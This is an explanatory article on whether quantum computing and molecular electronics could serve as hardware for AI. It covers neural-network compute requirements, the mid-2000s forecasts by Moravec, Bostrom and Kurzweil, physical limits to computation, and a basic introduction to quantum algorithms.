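# Quantum computing and molecular electronics as future hardware for AI, from the mid-2000s to today

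## What AI needs from computing hardware

Quantum computing and molecular electronics are two proposed alternatives to the conventional silicon chip. A quantum computer computes with physical systems that obey quantum mechanics, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits. Molecular electronics uses single molecules, thin layers of molecules or carbon nanotubes as switches and wires. In the mid-2000s, both appeared in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters expected silicon chips to stop improving but argued that computing power would keep growing, as it had when earlier technologies such as the vacuum tube were replaced. They usually expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace silicon, and considered quantum computers a more doubtful candidate.

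Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which need hardware that can do a vast number of very simple calculations at a low price. Whether quantum computing or molecular electronics could serve as AI hardware depends on how well it meets that need.

### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of layers of many small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a stored number, called a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, usually after an adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the data. Engineers measure the work in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

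All the units in a layer typically receive the same inputs, so the layer's main computation is multiplying a matrix (a table) of weights by a list of inputs. Machines usually process many of these lists at once, and the lists together form a second matrix. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn FLOP, because the result has mn entries and each needs k multiplications and about as many additions. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) uses this formula to derive the FLOP count for a whole language model.

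*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The model has 126 layers, each of which expands a list of 16,384 numbers to 53,248 and then shrinks it back. A matrix of those dimensions holds 872 million weights, and passing one token (a word or piece of a word) through it takes 1.7 billion FLOP.

Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) analysed the training of one layer of BERT, an earlier language model, and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8 per cent of the operations.

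Counting in this way yields a rule of thumb for training compute, the total number of operations that go into fitting a model to its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a token passes forward through the network, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training then works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. This takes about twice as many operations, 4 per weight, because each layer now needs two matrix products, one to calculate how the error depends on the layer's inputs and another to calculate how it depends on the layer's weights. The total is 6 operations per weight for each token.

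The rule is approximate because it ignores the computation that grows with the length of the text the model considers at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that computation would add about 4 per cent for Llama 3 405B at the length Meta used in the main stage of training. Mixture-of-experts models need a larger correction because they send each token through only some of their weights. For these models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the parameters active for a given token.

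Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the model's 405 billion parameters and by the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure the Llama Team reports. The training ran on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are graphics processors (GPUs) adapted to AI work, and each chip performed about 400 trillion FLOP/s in practice. At that rate, the training would take about 67 days on all 16,384 chips and about 3,000 years on one.

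Other developers have since used more computation to train their models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips, estimates that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, thirteen times the figure for Llama. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question from September 2025, cites this estimate. An undated summary by Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

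It may well have lost that place. OpenAI described the training of GPT-6 Astra as its largest run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but the total compute can't be calculated without knowing how long the chips ran. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts a recent run at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and tentatively attributes it to Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is one writer's inference, and Epoch's figure for Grok 4 has better support. The difference hardly matters for judging hardware, since training a frontier model takes roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations either way. Forecasters in the 2000s had no such models to measure, and mostly based their targets on estimates of the brain's processing power.

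### Transistors, molecular switches and qubits

Nearly all of this arithmetic runs on transistors. A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. A few transistors make a logic circuit, which can check, for example, whether two inputs are both 1, and a few thousand make a circuit that multiplies two numbers. Transistors also amplify weak signals back to full strength, so a signal can pass through a long chain of circuits without fading.

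Almost every computer chip uses CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a silicon technology that pairs transistors of two opposite types so that one is off when the other is on. Current flows mainly when the transistors switch, so an idle circuit draws little power. This is a large part of why designers can put billions of transistors on one chip without overheating it.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put the period at one year in 1965 and lengthened it to two in 1975. The law describes what the industry achieved, and nothing in physics guarantees the doubling.

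People often use "Moore's law" loosely for any growth in computing power, which conflates transistor density with price-performance. Transistor density is the number of transistors in a given area. Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines it. Denser chips usually bring better price-performance, but so do better designs and less precise arithmetic, and an expensive manufacturing process can cancel the gain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) compares two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022. The H100 cost six times as much and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, whereas a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given a factor of eight. Epoch's average since the early 2010s is slower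 than that pace, at a doubling every two and a half years, or a factor of about five over six years.

In molecular electronics, a switch is a molecule, or a very thin layer of molecules, that can rest in either of two states with different electrical resistance. One voltage switches it between states, and a smaller voltage reads the state without changing it. The switch may be only a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, so a memory built from such switches could be extremely dense. But a memory does no arithmetic, and operations per dollar can't be calculated from its density alone. Many molecular switches also have only two terminals and cannot amplify, so they need transistors nearby to restore their signals.

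A qubit is a two-state quantum system that serves as the unit of quantum information. Its state has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the original combination. Describing n qubits together takes 2ⁿ such numbers, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 qubits, but measuring those 50 qubits returns only 50 ordinary bits. To get any benefit, an algorithm must make the contributions of wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. For those problems, a quantum computer may need only about the square root of the number of steps that a classical computer needs (a quadratic speedup), or about the logarithm (an exponential speedup). Because qubits are also fragile, engineers plan to encode each protected (or "logical")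 qubit in several physical ones, which lets the machine detect and correct errors.

### Five measures for a new technology

Announcements of new devices tend to dwell on one impressive property, such as the smallest memory cell or the fastest switch. A technology that is to take over AI's arithmetic from CMOS must do tolerably well on five things at once:

1. the number of devices that work together in one machine;
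2. the operations it performs per dollar and per joule of energy;
3. its error rate;
4. the speed at which data can go in and results can come out;
5. whether factories can mass-produce it and programmers can program it.

The Llama 3 run provides a benchmark for most of these. An H100 contains about 80 billion transistors, and Meta used 16,384 of these chips together on one problem. A chip with a thousand working molecular switches would be about 26 doublings behind a single H100, or about fifty years at the pace of Moore's law. This is only a rough measure of the gap, since early silicon chips also had few transistors, and a technology that could use the silicon industry's factories might advance much faster.

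An H100 at its release price of $34,000 delivers about 12 billion FLOP/s per dollar at the speed Meta achieved. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, which works out to about 570 billion operations per joule. Both figures exclude cooling, networks and buildings. Energy has to be considered separately from price because a buyer with plenty of money may still be unable to get enough electricity. Epoch AI estimates that all AI data centres had a combined power capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of the state of New York.

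Silicon chips also keep improving. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If that pace held, a rival technology that took ten years to develop would have to compete with chips offering about fifty times as much performance per dollar as when its development began. A slow and expensive quantum computer can still beat silicon if its algorithm needs far fewer steps, so the fair comparison is the total time and cost of reaching the same answer.

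Neural networks tolerate considerable imprecision. According to Epoch AI, common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput. Unreliable devices can do more harm than low precision, because rounding shifts a number by a small and predictable amount, whereas a faulty switch can turn a small number into an enormous one, and the error can spread through everything computed afterwards.

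Silicon's record here is hard to match. The Llama Team attributes 148 interruptions of Llama 3's training to faulty GPUs but only 6 to silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong results without warning. Each of the 6 cases may have spoiled many operations, and other cases may have gone unnoticed. But even if each of the 6 had spoiled a million operations, that would be fewer than one operation in 10¹⁷.

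Input and output are easy to overlook because FLOP/s figures leave them out. In the BERT measurements by Ivanov and colleagues, matrix multiplication made up 99.8 per cent of the operations but took only 61 per cent of the running time. Most of the remaining time went on steps that do almost no arithmetic and mainly wait for data from memory. Those measurements used chips from before 2020, and the exact split will differ today, but the problem remains. At two bytes each, the weights of Llama 3 405B fill 810 gigabytes, ten times the memory of one H100, so the model must be split across chips that constantly exchange numbers. The network links between Meta's servers carry 400 gigabits a second, or 25 billion two-byte numbers. A chip performs 400 trillion operations in the same second, so it must do about 16,000 operations with each number that arrives over such a link to avoid sitting idle.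 Matrix multiplication makes this possible because a weight, once on the chip, can be used for thousands of tokens. A device that computes quickly but loads its data slowly gains nothing unless its task allows reuse on that scale. The index that Epoch AI introduced in November 2026 for comparing chips that run finished models includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. A new technology must either fit into this supply chain or have a new one built for it.

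Hardware for AI must also come with software, which is difficult to develop. Ivanov and colleagues made BERT train 1.19 times as fast on the same hardware by reorganising how data moved. Meta's engineers modified Nvidia's library for communication between chips and split their model across the machine in four ways at once, but their chips still ran at only 38 to 43 per cent of peak speed.

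## The argument from compute trends up to 2005

The best-known case that computing power would keep growing after silicon chips stopped improving came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford; and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on pattern recognition for more than thirty years. All three wanted to know when machines would match human intelligence. They began with hardware, estimating how many operations a second the brain performs and then extending the past growth in computing power until it reached that number.

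Moravec had made a version of this argument in 1978 in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He put the gap between computers and nervous systems at a factor of a million and thought ten years of progress could close it. Moravec (1998) developed the argument fully in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and Bostrom (1998) reached a similar conclusion in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* Kurzweil (2001) made the boldest version of the argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* and expanded it in the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

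### The steps of the argument

Their versions differ in detail, but they share these steps:

1. The quantity that matters is how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys, whatever kind of device supplies it.
2. This quantity has grown exponentially, or faster, since about 1900.
3. The growth outlasted several technologies. Each ran into limits, and another took over.
4. Silicon chips will run into limits too, but laboratories already have candidates to replace them.
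5. Computing power will therefore keep growing at roughly its past rate until a machine, and later a cheap machine, performs as many operations a second as a brain.

The choice of measure in step 1 is important because Moore's law, as originally defined by transistor density, ends when transistors stop shrinking. Bostrom proposed using the name for exponential growth in price-performance instead, which can continue with some other device.

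Moravec relied least on step 4. He expected manufacturers to stretch existing techniques for another decade, until a chip could perform more than 100,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). They would then use descendants of the same factory equipment to add tiny components that exploit the wave-like behaviour of electrons. These components would do ordinary logic, so a chip built from them would not be a quantum computer. He thought molecular and quantum computers would matter eventually, but that "humanlike robots are likely to arrive without their help".

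Bostrom also looked first to improvements in ordinary chips, such as finer lithography, stacked layers, new materials and more processors working in parallel. He mentioned successors to silicon only in a footnote, saying that in the longer term "we also have to consider molecular nanotechnology and maybe quantum computing". Kurzweil, by contrast, centred his theory on the change of technology.

### Kurzweil's five technologies and the sixth

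Kurzweil calls each computing technology a "paradigm" and says its performance per dollar follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as engineers exhaust the method. He counts five technologies since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. As one levels off, the next takes over, and the successive S-curves form a single rising line.

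Kurzweil's favourite example is vacuum tubes. In a talk published by the website Edge in the early 2000s, he described how engineers kept shrinking the tubes until they could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors already had a niche market in radios, and computer makers switched to them.

He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, with transistors only a few atoms across. He thought it obvious that the sixth technology would be three-dimensional circuits, since chips were flat while the brain packs its connections into three dimensions. He preferred carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide. In 2001 he wrote that nanotube circuits filling one cubic inch would have a million times the brain's computing power.

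In the 2005 book, Kurzweil names the sixth technology as three-dimensional molecular computing and calls nanotubes "still the best bet". He then covers single molecules, self-assembly, DNA, electron spin and light, and ends with quantum computing, about which he is cautious. He puts the state of the art at about ten qubits and warns that each extra qubit might make the engineering exponentially harder. He thinks even a machine with hundreds of qubits would remain a special-purpose device.

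He had no such doubts about molecular computing. In the Edge talk he said the idea had been controversial in 1999 but now had "universal belief" in its feasibility. Kurzweil (2007) called this a mainstream view, cited the confidence of Intel's engineers and expected a nanotube circuit on the market the following year. These statements are evidence of opinion, and nobody had built a molecular processor at the time.

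The 2001 essay also offers a mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, which gives an ordinary exponential. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially as well, so that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. The solution is a double exponential,

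W ∝ exp(k·e^(at)),

where k and a are constants. In a double exponential the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay is actually a slower function, an exponential of t², but the equations do give a double exponential.) The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 8 months in 2050.

The model doesn't represent physical limits or exhausted technologies. It can't be evidence that a successor to silicon will arrive, because it assumes the growth that the successor would have to provide.

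The physicist Theodore Modis was one of the sharpest critics of Kurzweil's book. He had published on the same subject ten years earlier, and the BBC's science programme *Horizon* had found even his work "too speculative". In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he accused Kurzweil of practising a "para-science" that neglected natural laws, precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. According to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student essay, his main point was that growth which looks exponential at first often turns out to follow an S-curve.

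Simple algebra explains why the two are so hard to tell apart. The standard S-curve, the logistic, is

N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling and t₀ the moment when growth is halfway there. Early on, this is almost identical to the exponential M·e^(a(t − t₀)), and the fraction by which it falls short always equals the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling the shortfall is 10 per cent. At half the ceiling it is 50 per cent, which puts the S-curve only one doubling behind. Computers sold in the same year could easily differ by more than that in performance per dollar, so a chart of past machines would give little warning of the bend.

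Kurzweil accepted part of this in advance. He wrote that Moore's law is an S-curve, like the growth of a rabbit population in a new habitat. But he held that the whole sequence of technologies draws on "relatively unbounded" resources, the growing power of its own tools and the variety of its surroundings, and that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy this century. This addresses the fear of a final limit, but it doesn't rule out a pause of ten or twenty years between technologies, which would be enough to upset his dates. The sequence as a whole could also follow an S-curve, and its slowdown would be just as hard to see in advance.

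The writer Kevin Kelly also criticised the book's arguments about exponential growth. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that by "singularity" he meant something like the edge of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see, rather than a point of infinite growth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was a milder critic. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that superintelligent machines and molecular robots were possible within a century, but less likely than people commonly supposed.

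### How much computing a brain does

Step 5 needs a target. Moravec took his from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function was well understood and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

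1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole.

Bostrom used this as his lower figure and calculated an upper one by counting signals. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second, though the product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Kurzweil used a similar method but assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

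The estimates varied widely between authors and also changed over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. The last tenfold increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

| Source | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | switching events in the brain | 10¹² |
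| Moravec, mid-1980s | retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | signals between neurons | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | signals between neurons | 10¹⁷ |
| Bostrom, 2005 postscript | detailed simulation of neurons | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row extrapolates from Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a small column of brain tissue in great detail. Bostrom treated it as an upper bound, since a machine might think as well as a brain without copying it so closely. None of these operations is quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with a range of seven orders of magnitude.

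The published comments on Moravec's paper contain some of the best early criticism. The neuroscience researcher Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a thin and highly specialised sheet, could represent the rest of the brain. He noted that scaling by neuron count would change the result by a factor of ten to a hundred. He wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but his numbers imply it was too large. He also made a separate estimate of 10¹⁶, based on the connections between columns of neurons in the cortex. Moravec replied that evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume, because two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one that is twice the size.

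Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned whether hardware was the bottleneck. He argued that if progress in AI followed the speed of researchers' machines, funders should dismiss most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have fast enough machines in year 20, while ten researchers sharing the same budget would have them in year 14. But he didn't believe ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time, which in effect concedes that hardware is only part of the problem. Hanson also objected that progress had followed computer speed mainly in fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because those fields needed fast machines. Those researchers worked on problems that they thought depended on how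 much a program knew.

Another gap in the brain estimates is that they cover only the speed at which a finished mind might run, not the total number of operations needed to train one. Moravec came closest to today's concern with training compute. He imagined factories training robots on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's own power, then copying the results into every robot they sold.

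### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom's calculation is the easiest to reproduce. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching T operations per second takes log₂(T / (1.5 × 10¹²)) doublings, which is about 6.1 for 10¹⁴ and 16.0 for 10¹⁷. Bostrom assumed that each doubling would take 12 or 18 months. The table also includes 24 months, the period Moore gave in 1975.

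| Doubling time | 10¹⁴ reached | Bostrom's printed date | 10¹⁷ reached | Bostrom's printed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2004 | 2004 | 2014 | 2015 |
| 18 months | 2007 | 2008 | 2022 | 2024 |
| 24 months | 2010 | – | 2030 | – |

His printed dates are up to two years later than the arithmetic gives. He doesn't explain the difference, but it is trivial given the other uncertainties. If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date shifts by only ten doublings. The growth rate matters more the further away the target is.

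These dates apply to the best supercomputer in the world. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would get machines of that power. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when "inexpensive original-model humans" were available by the million. He therefore based his forecast on when such a computer would cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. Kurzweil, whose target for computing power was 200 times higher, expected a machine that met it to cost the same around 2023.

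Supercomputers reached the lower target roughly on schedule. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which implied that top speeds had doubled in just under 13 months on average since 1997. Much of the gain came from putting more processors into one machine. A supercomputer's speed also depends on its owner's budget, so the record was weaker evidence about price-performance, the quantity in step 1. Bostrom saw no accompanying dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033, and that he had meant only to present the case for an early date.

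### What the trend can support

Kurzweil drew his curve through 49 machines that he called famous, and Moravec used about 150 built between 1900 and 1997. Each man chose his own machines. Choosing famous ones biases the sample, because a computer usually becomes famous by outperforming its predecessors. A chart of such machines shows the best available at each date, which is acceptable for forecasting when the best will reach some target. Kurzweil also noted in 2007 that Moravec's chart contained different computers and showed the same progression.

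The early points are less reliable. Kurzweil's examples include "Robinson", which he describes as a relay machine that cracked the Enigma code. The machine known as Heath Robinson was used against a different German cipher, Lorenz, and calculations per second means little for a codebreaking device. Both charts also express performance per $1,000, although nobody could buy a thousandth of a million-dollar computer. Sandberg complained that MIPS depend heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design.

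None of this undermines step 2. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, performance per dollar rose by a factor of more than 10¹⁴ in the twentieth century, so tenfold errors make little difference to the total. They matter more to the claim that growth was speeding up, which Kurzweil's dates depend on. On his curve, performance per dollar has to double about 23 times after 2000 before $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain. Doubling every year gives his date of 2023, doubling every 18 months gives 2034, and doubling every two years gives 2046.

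Kurzweil applied his law to technology in general, where the choice of examples is a bigger problem. A later LessWrong post, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, accuses him of cherry-picking, saying the book leaves out many technologies that have broken the law. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* reports that the physicist Jonathan Huebner reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's, that innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. The article considers Huebner as "kooky" as Kurzweil.

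Step 3 rests on very few cases. Five technologies give only four transitions, and the count depends on what counts as a separate technology. Bostrom's list also has four, but only because he treats integrated circuits and very large integrated circuits as separate technologies. If only a new kind of switch counts, there are just two transitions, from the relay to the vacuum tube and from the tube to the transistor, because an integrated circuit is a better way to make and connect transistors.

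Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how likely such a short run is to continue. After n successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 83 per cent for four transitions and 75 per cent for two. These figures are too high, because the rule assumes that the cases are alike and that nobody picked the series for its success, whereas forecasters wrote about computing because it had kept growing. The rule also doesn't estimate how long the next transition will take or whether growth will be as fast afterwards.

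Moravec and Kurzweil supported the pattern with a causal explanation, that when a technology nears its limits, people invest in finding the next one. Moravec concluded that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way." His evidence came from the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres and experienced engineers warned that chip features could not shrink much further. They worried about heat, stray radiation, interference between wires and the wavelength of the light used to print the circuits. Chip makers solved all of these problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years.

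This is a good reason to distrust engineers who announce the end of chip progress. But a series of improvements to the silicon chip rescued the industry in the 1970s, so the episode is weak evidence about whether silicon can be replaced. The transistor is a better example of replacement, but Bell Labs invented it in 1947 to get better amplifiers and switches for the telephone network. Electronic computers were barely two years old then, and no one had reached the limits of vacuum tubes for computing, so computer makers were lucky that a replacement was ready when they needed one.

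A successor can also work but fail to take over. Airliners became much faster when jets replaced propellers in the 1950s. Supersonic flight was the obvious next step, and Concorde carried passengers for 27 years, but it cost too much to run and airlines went back to slower aircraft. Kurzweil's book describes a similar stage, in which "false pretenders" challenge an established technology and lose because they lack some essential quality, as the cassette tape did against the vinyl record. He was sure that a later challenger would win, but he gave no way to tell in advance whether a challenger was a false pretender or the eventual winner.

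Bostrom wrote that progress could also slow when the industry's spending levelled off, as it eventually must after decades of growth. He noted that a modern chip factory could cost more than $2 billion and that the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development. Moravec saw the rising cost of factories as a sign of healthy competition, because smaller plants could make the same chips at a somewhat higher price.

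### What physics allows

Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012. Chips might keep improving after that, but the law would not be a reason to expect it. This restriction weakens his forecast more than he acknowledged. He expected silicon technology in its existing form to reach its physical limit around 2007. Hardware was due to match his lower estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008, so reaching it would hardly require a successor technology. The upper estimate was due to be matched between 2015 and 2024, entirely after the period in which he trusted the trend.

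For later dates, he said, forecasters would have to look directly at what is physically feasible. By 2005 there was a considerable literature on that. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, had shown in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat,

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 in Meta's Llama 3 run spent about 1.8 × 10⁻¹² joules on each operation, or 600 million times as much. An operation on two numbers erases many bits, but even if it erased 10,000, the chip would still be using about 60,000 times the minimum.

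A machine at Landauer's limit that erased 10,000 bits per operation could match Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's computing speed on about 3 watts. Matching it with H100s would take 250 chips and 175,000 watts. The limit applies only to erasure, so a machine that erased fewer bits could use even less power. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. In practice a machine has to correct errors, and each correction erases something.

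Eric Drexler, an engineer and the leading advocate of molecular nanotechnology, designed a purely mechanical computer in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). Its switches are rods a few atoms thick that carry small knobs. A rod can slide unless a knob on a crossing rod blocks it, and its position represents 0 or 1. After each step the rods spring back, so the machine recovers most of the energy. A cubic centimetre would hold 10¹² processors and perform about 10²¹ operations per second, 10,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain.

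Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, asked in 2000 what the laws of nature permit regardless of design. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can move from one distinguishable state to another, and the limit depends on the system's energy E:

maximum operations per second = 2E / πħ,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer became available as energy, by E = mc², it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Such a computer would have much in common with a thermonuclear explosion. Still, the figure is about 120 doublings above the speed of an H100, so the ultimate limits of physics pose no threat to growth for a very long time.

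Kurzweil used results of this kind to answer critics who said that exponential growth must stop. They answer that objection well but are much less useful for forecasting. Landauer and Lloyd calculated physical limits, which don't show how fast hardware will approach them. Drexler went further by designing a particular machine, but building it would require a factory that could place trillions of atoms with almost no mistakes, and no such factory existed. His calculations address AI hardware's needs for density, speed and energy, but omit the cost of developing a way to manufacture it.

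The transistor shows how long it can take to turn a physically possible device into a practical one. Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a transistor controlled by an electric field in 1925. Nearly all of today's chips use transistors that work on this principle, but the materials of his day were too impure, and engineers at Bell Labs did not demonstrate a practical silicon version until about 1960. A feasibility study in 1925 could have shown that the device broke no law of physics, but not that a practical version was 35 years away. Bostrom conceded in 1998 that even if people want a technology and physics allows it, a feasibility study "will still not tell us when it will happen".

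## Quantum computing up to 2006

Kurzweil placed quantum computing last among the possible successors to silicon, and Bostrom gave it only a "maybe". By 2006 a few physics laboratories had working quantum computers, but the largest had about a dozen qubits and could run only very short programs. *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004) is the best guide to the field in those years. The eighteen specialists of the Quantum Information Science and Technology Experts Panel wrote it for ARDA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Whether such machines could ever do the arithmetic AI needs depended on which calculations they could speed up and how many steps they could take before an error ruined the result.

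### How a quantum computation runs

A quantum computation starts with every qubit in a known state, normally 0. The machine then applies a sequence of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits at a time. Physically, a gate may be a pulse of laser light or radio waves. A one-qubit gate changes the qubit's amplitudes, the numbers α and β in its state. The most common two-qubit gate, the controlled-NOT or CNOT, flips one qubit if the other is 1. After the last gate, the machine measures the qubits and returns ordinary bits.

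Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. The Hadamard gate, for example, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. After one Hadamard gate, a qubit that started as 0 is equally likely to give 0 or 1. A second Hadamard gate makes it certain to give 0 again. The two routes to the result 1 have amplitudes of +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +1/2 each, which add up to 1. Physicists call this interference, and quantum algorithms depend on it.

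Applying a Hadamard gate to each of n qubits produces an equal combination of all 2ⁿ possible inputs. A circuit that calculates a function f then acts on the whole combination, and the result is

(1/√2ⁿ) Σ |x⟩|f(x)⟩,

where every input x appears next to its answer f(x). The Experts Panel described this as "an extraordinarily large number of computations" that happen simultaneously. Popular accounts often go further and claim that a quantum computer tries every answer and picks the right one. But measuring this state returns a single x, chosen at random, together with its f(x). An ordinary computer could do just as well by picking x at random and calculating f once. To do better, the quantum computer needs further gates that make the useless results cancel before the measurement.

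### Shor's and Grover's algorithms

In 1994, Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a way to arrange this cancellation for factoring. Factoring a large number means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it, and much of the world's encryption relied on this being too slow for any computer. In 2001, Vandersypen, Steffen and colleagues ran the algorithm on 15, the smallest number for which it works, and reported the result in *Experimental realization of Shor's quantum factoring algorithm using nuclear magnetic resonance*.

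The algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. Take a number with no factor in common with 15, such as 7, and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13 and so on. They repeat every four steps, so the period is r = 4. A quantum computer finds the period like this:

1. It prepares a register of three qubits in an equal combination of x = 0 to 7.
2. It calculates the remainder of 7ˣ in a second register. Each x now appears next to its remainder.
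3. It applies a sequence of gates known as the quantum Fourier transform to the first register. Each x then contributes an amplitude proportional to e^(2πixy/8) to each possible result y. The inputs 0 and 4 have the same remainder, so their contributions, 1 and e^(πiy), combine. They reinforce each other when y is even and cancel when y is odd. The same happens with 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7.
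4. It measures the first register and gets 0, 2, 4 or 6, which are the multiples of 8/r. A result of 2 gives 2/8 = 1/4, which reveals a period of 4, and 6 gives 3/4, which does too. If the result is 0 or 4, the period remains unclear and the computer runs again.

An ordinary computer then halves the period to get 2 and calculates 7², which is 49. It finds the factors that the numbers on either side share with 15, which are 3 for 48 and 5 for 50.

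The method works because a period is a property of all the remainders together, and interference can reveal it without revealing any single remainder. According to Vandersypen and colleagues, the number of steps for an l-digit number grows as l³, compared with 2^(l^(1/3)) for the best known classical method. Doubling the number of digits therefore multiplies the quantum computer's work by only eight. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method doesn't exist.

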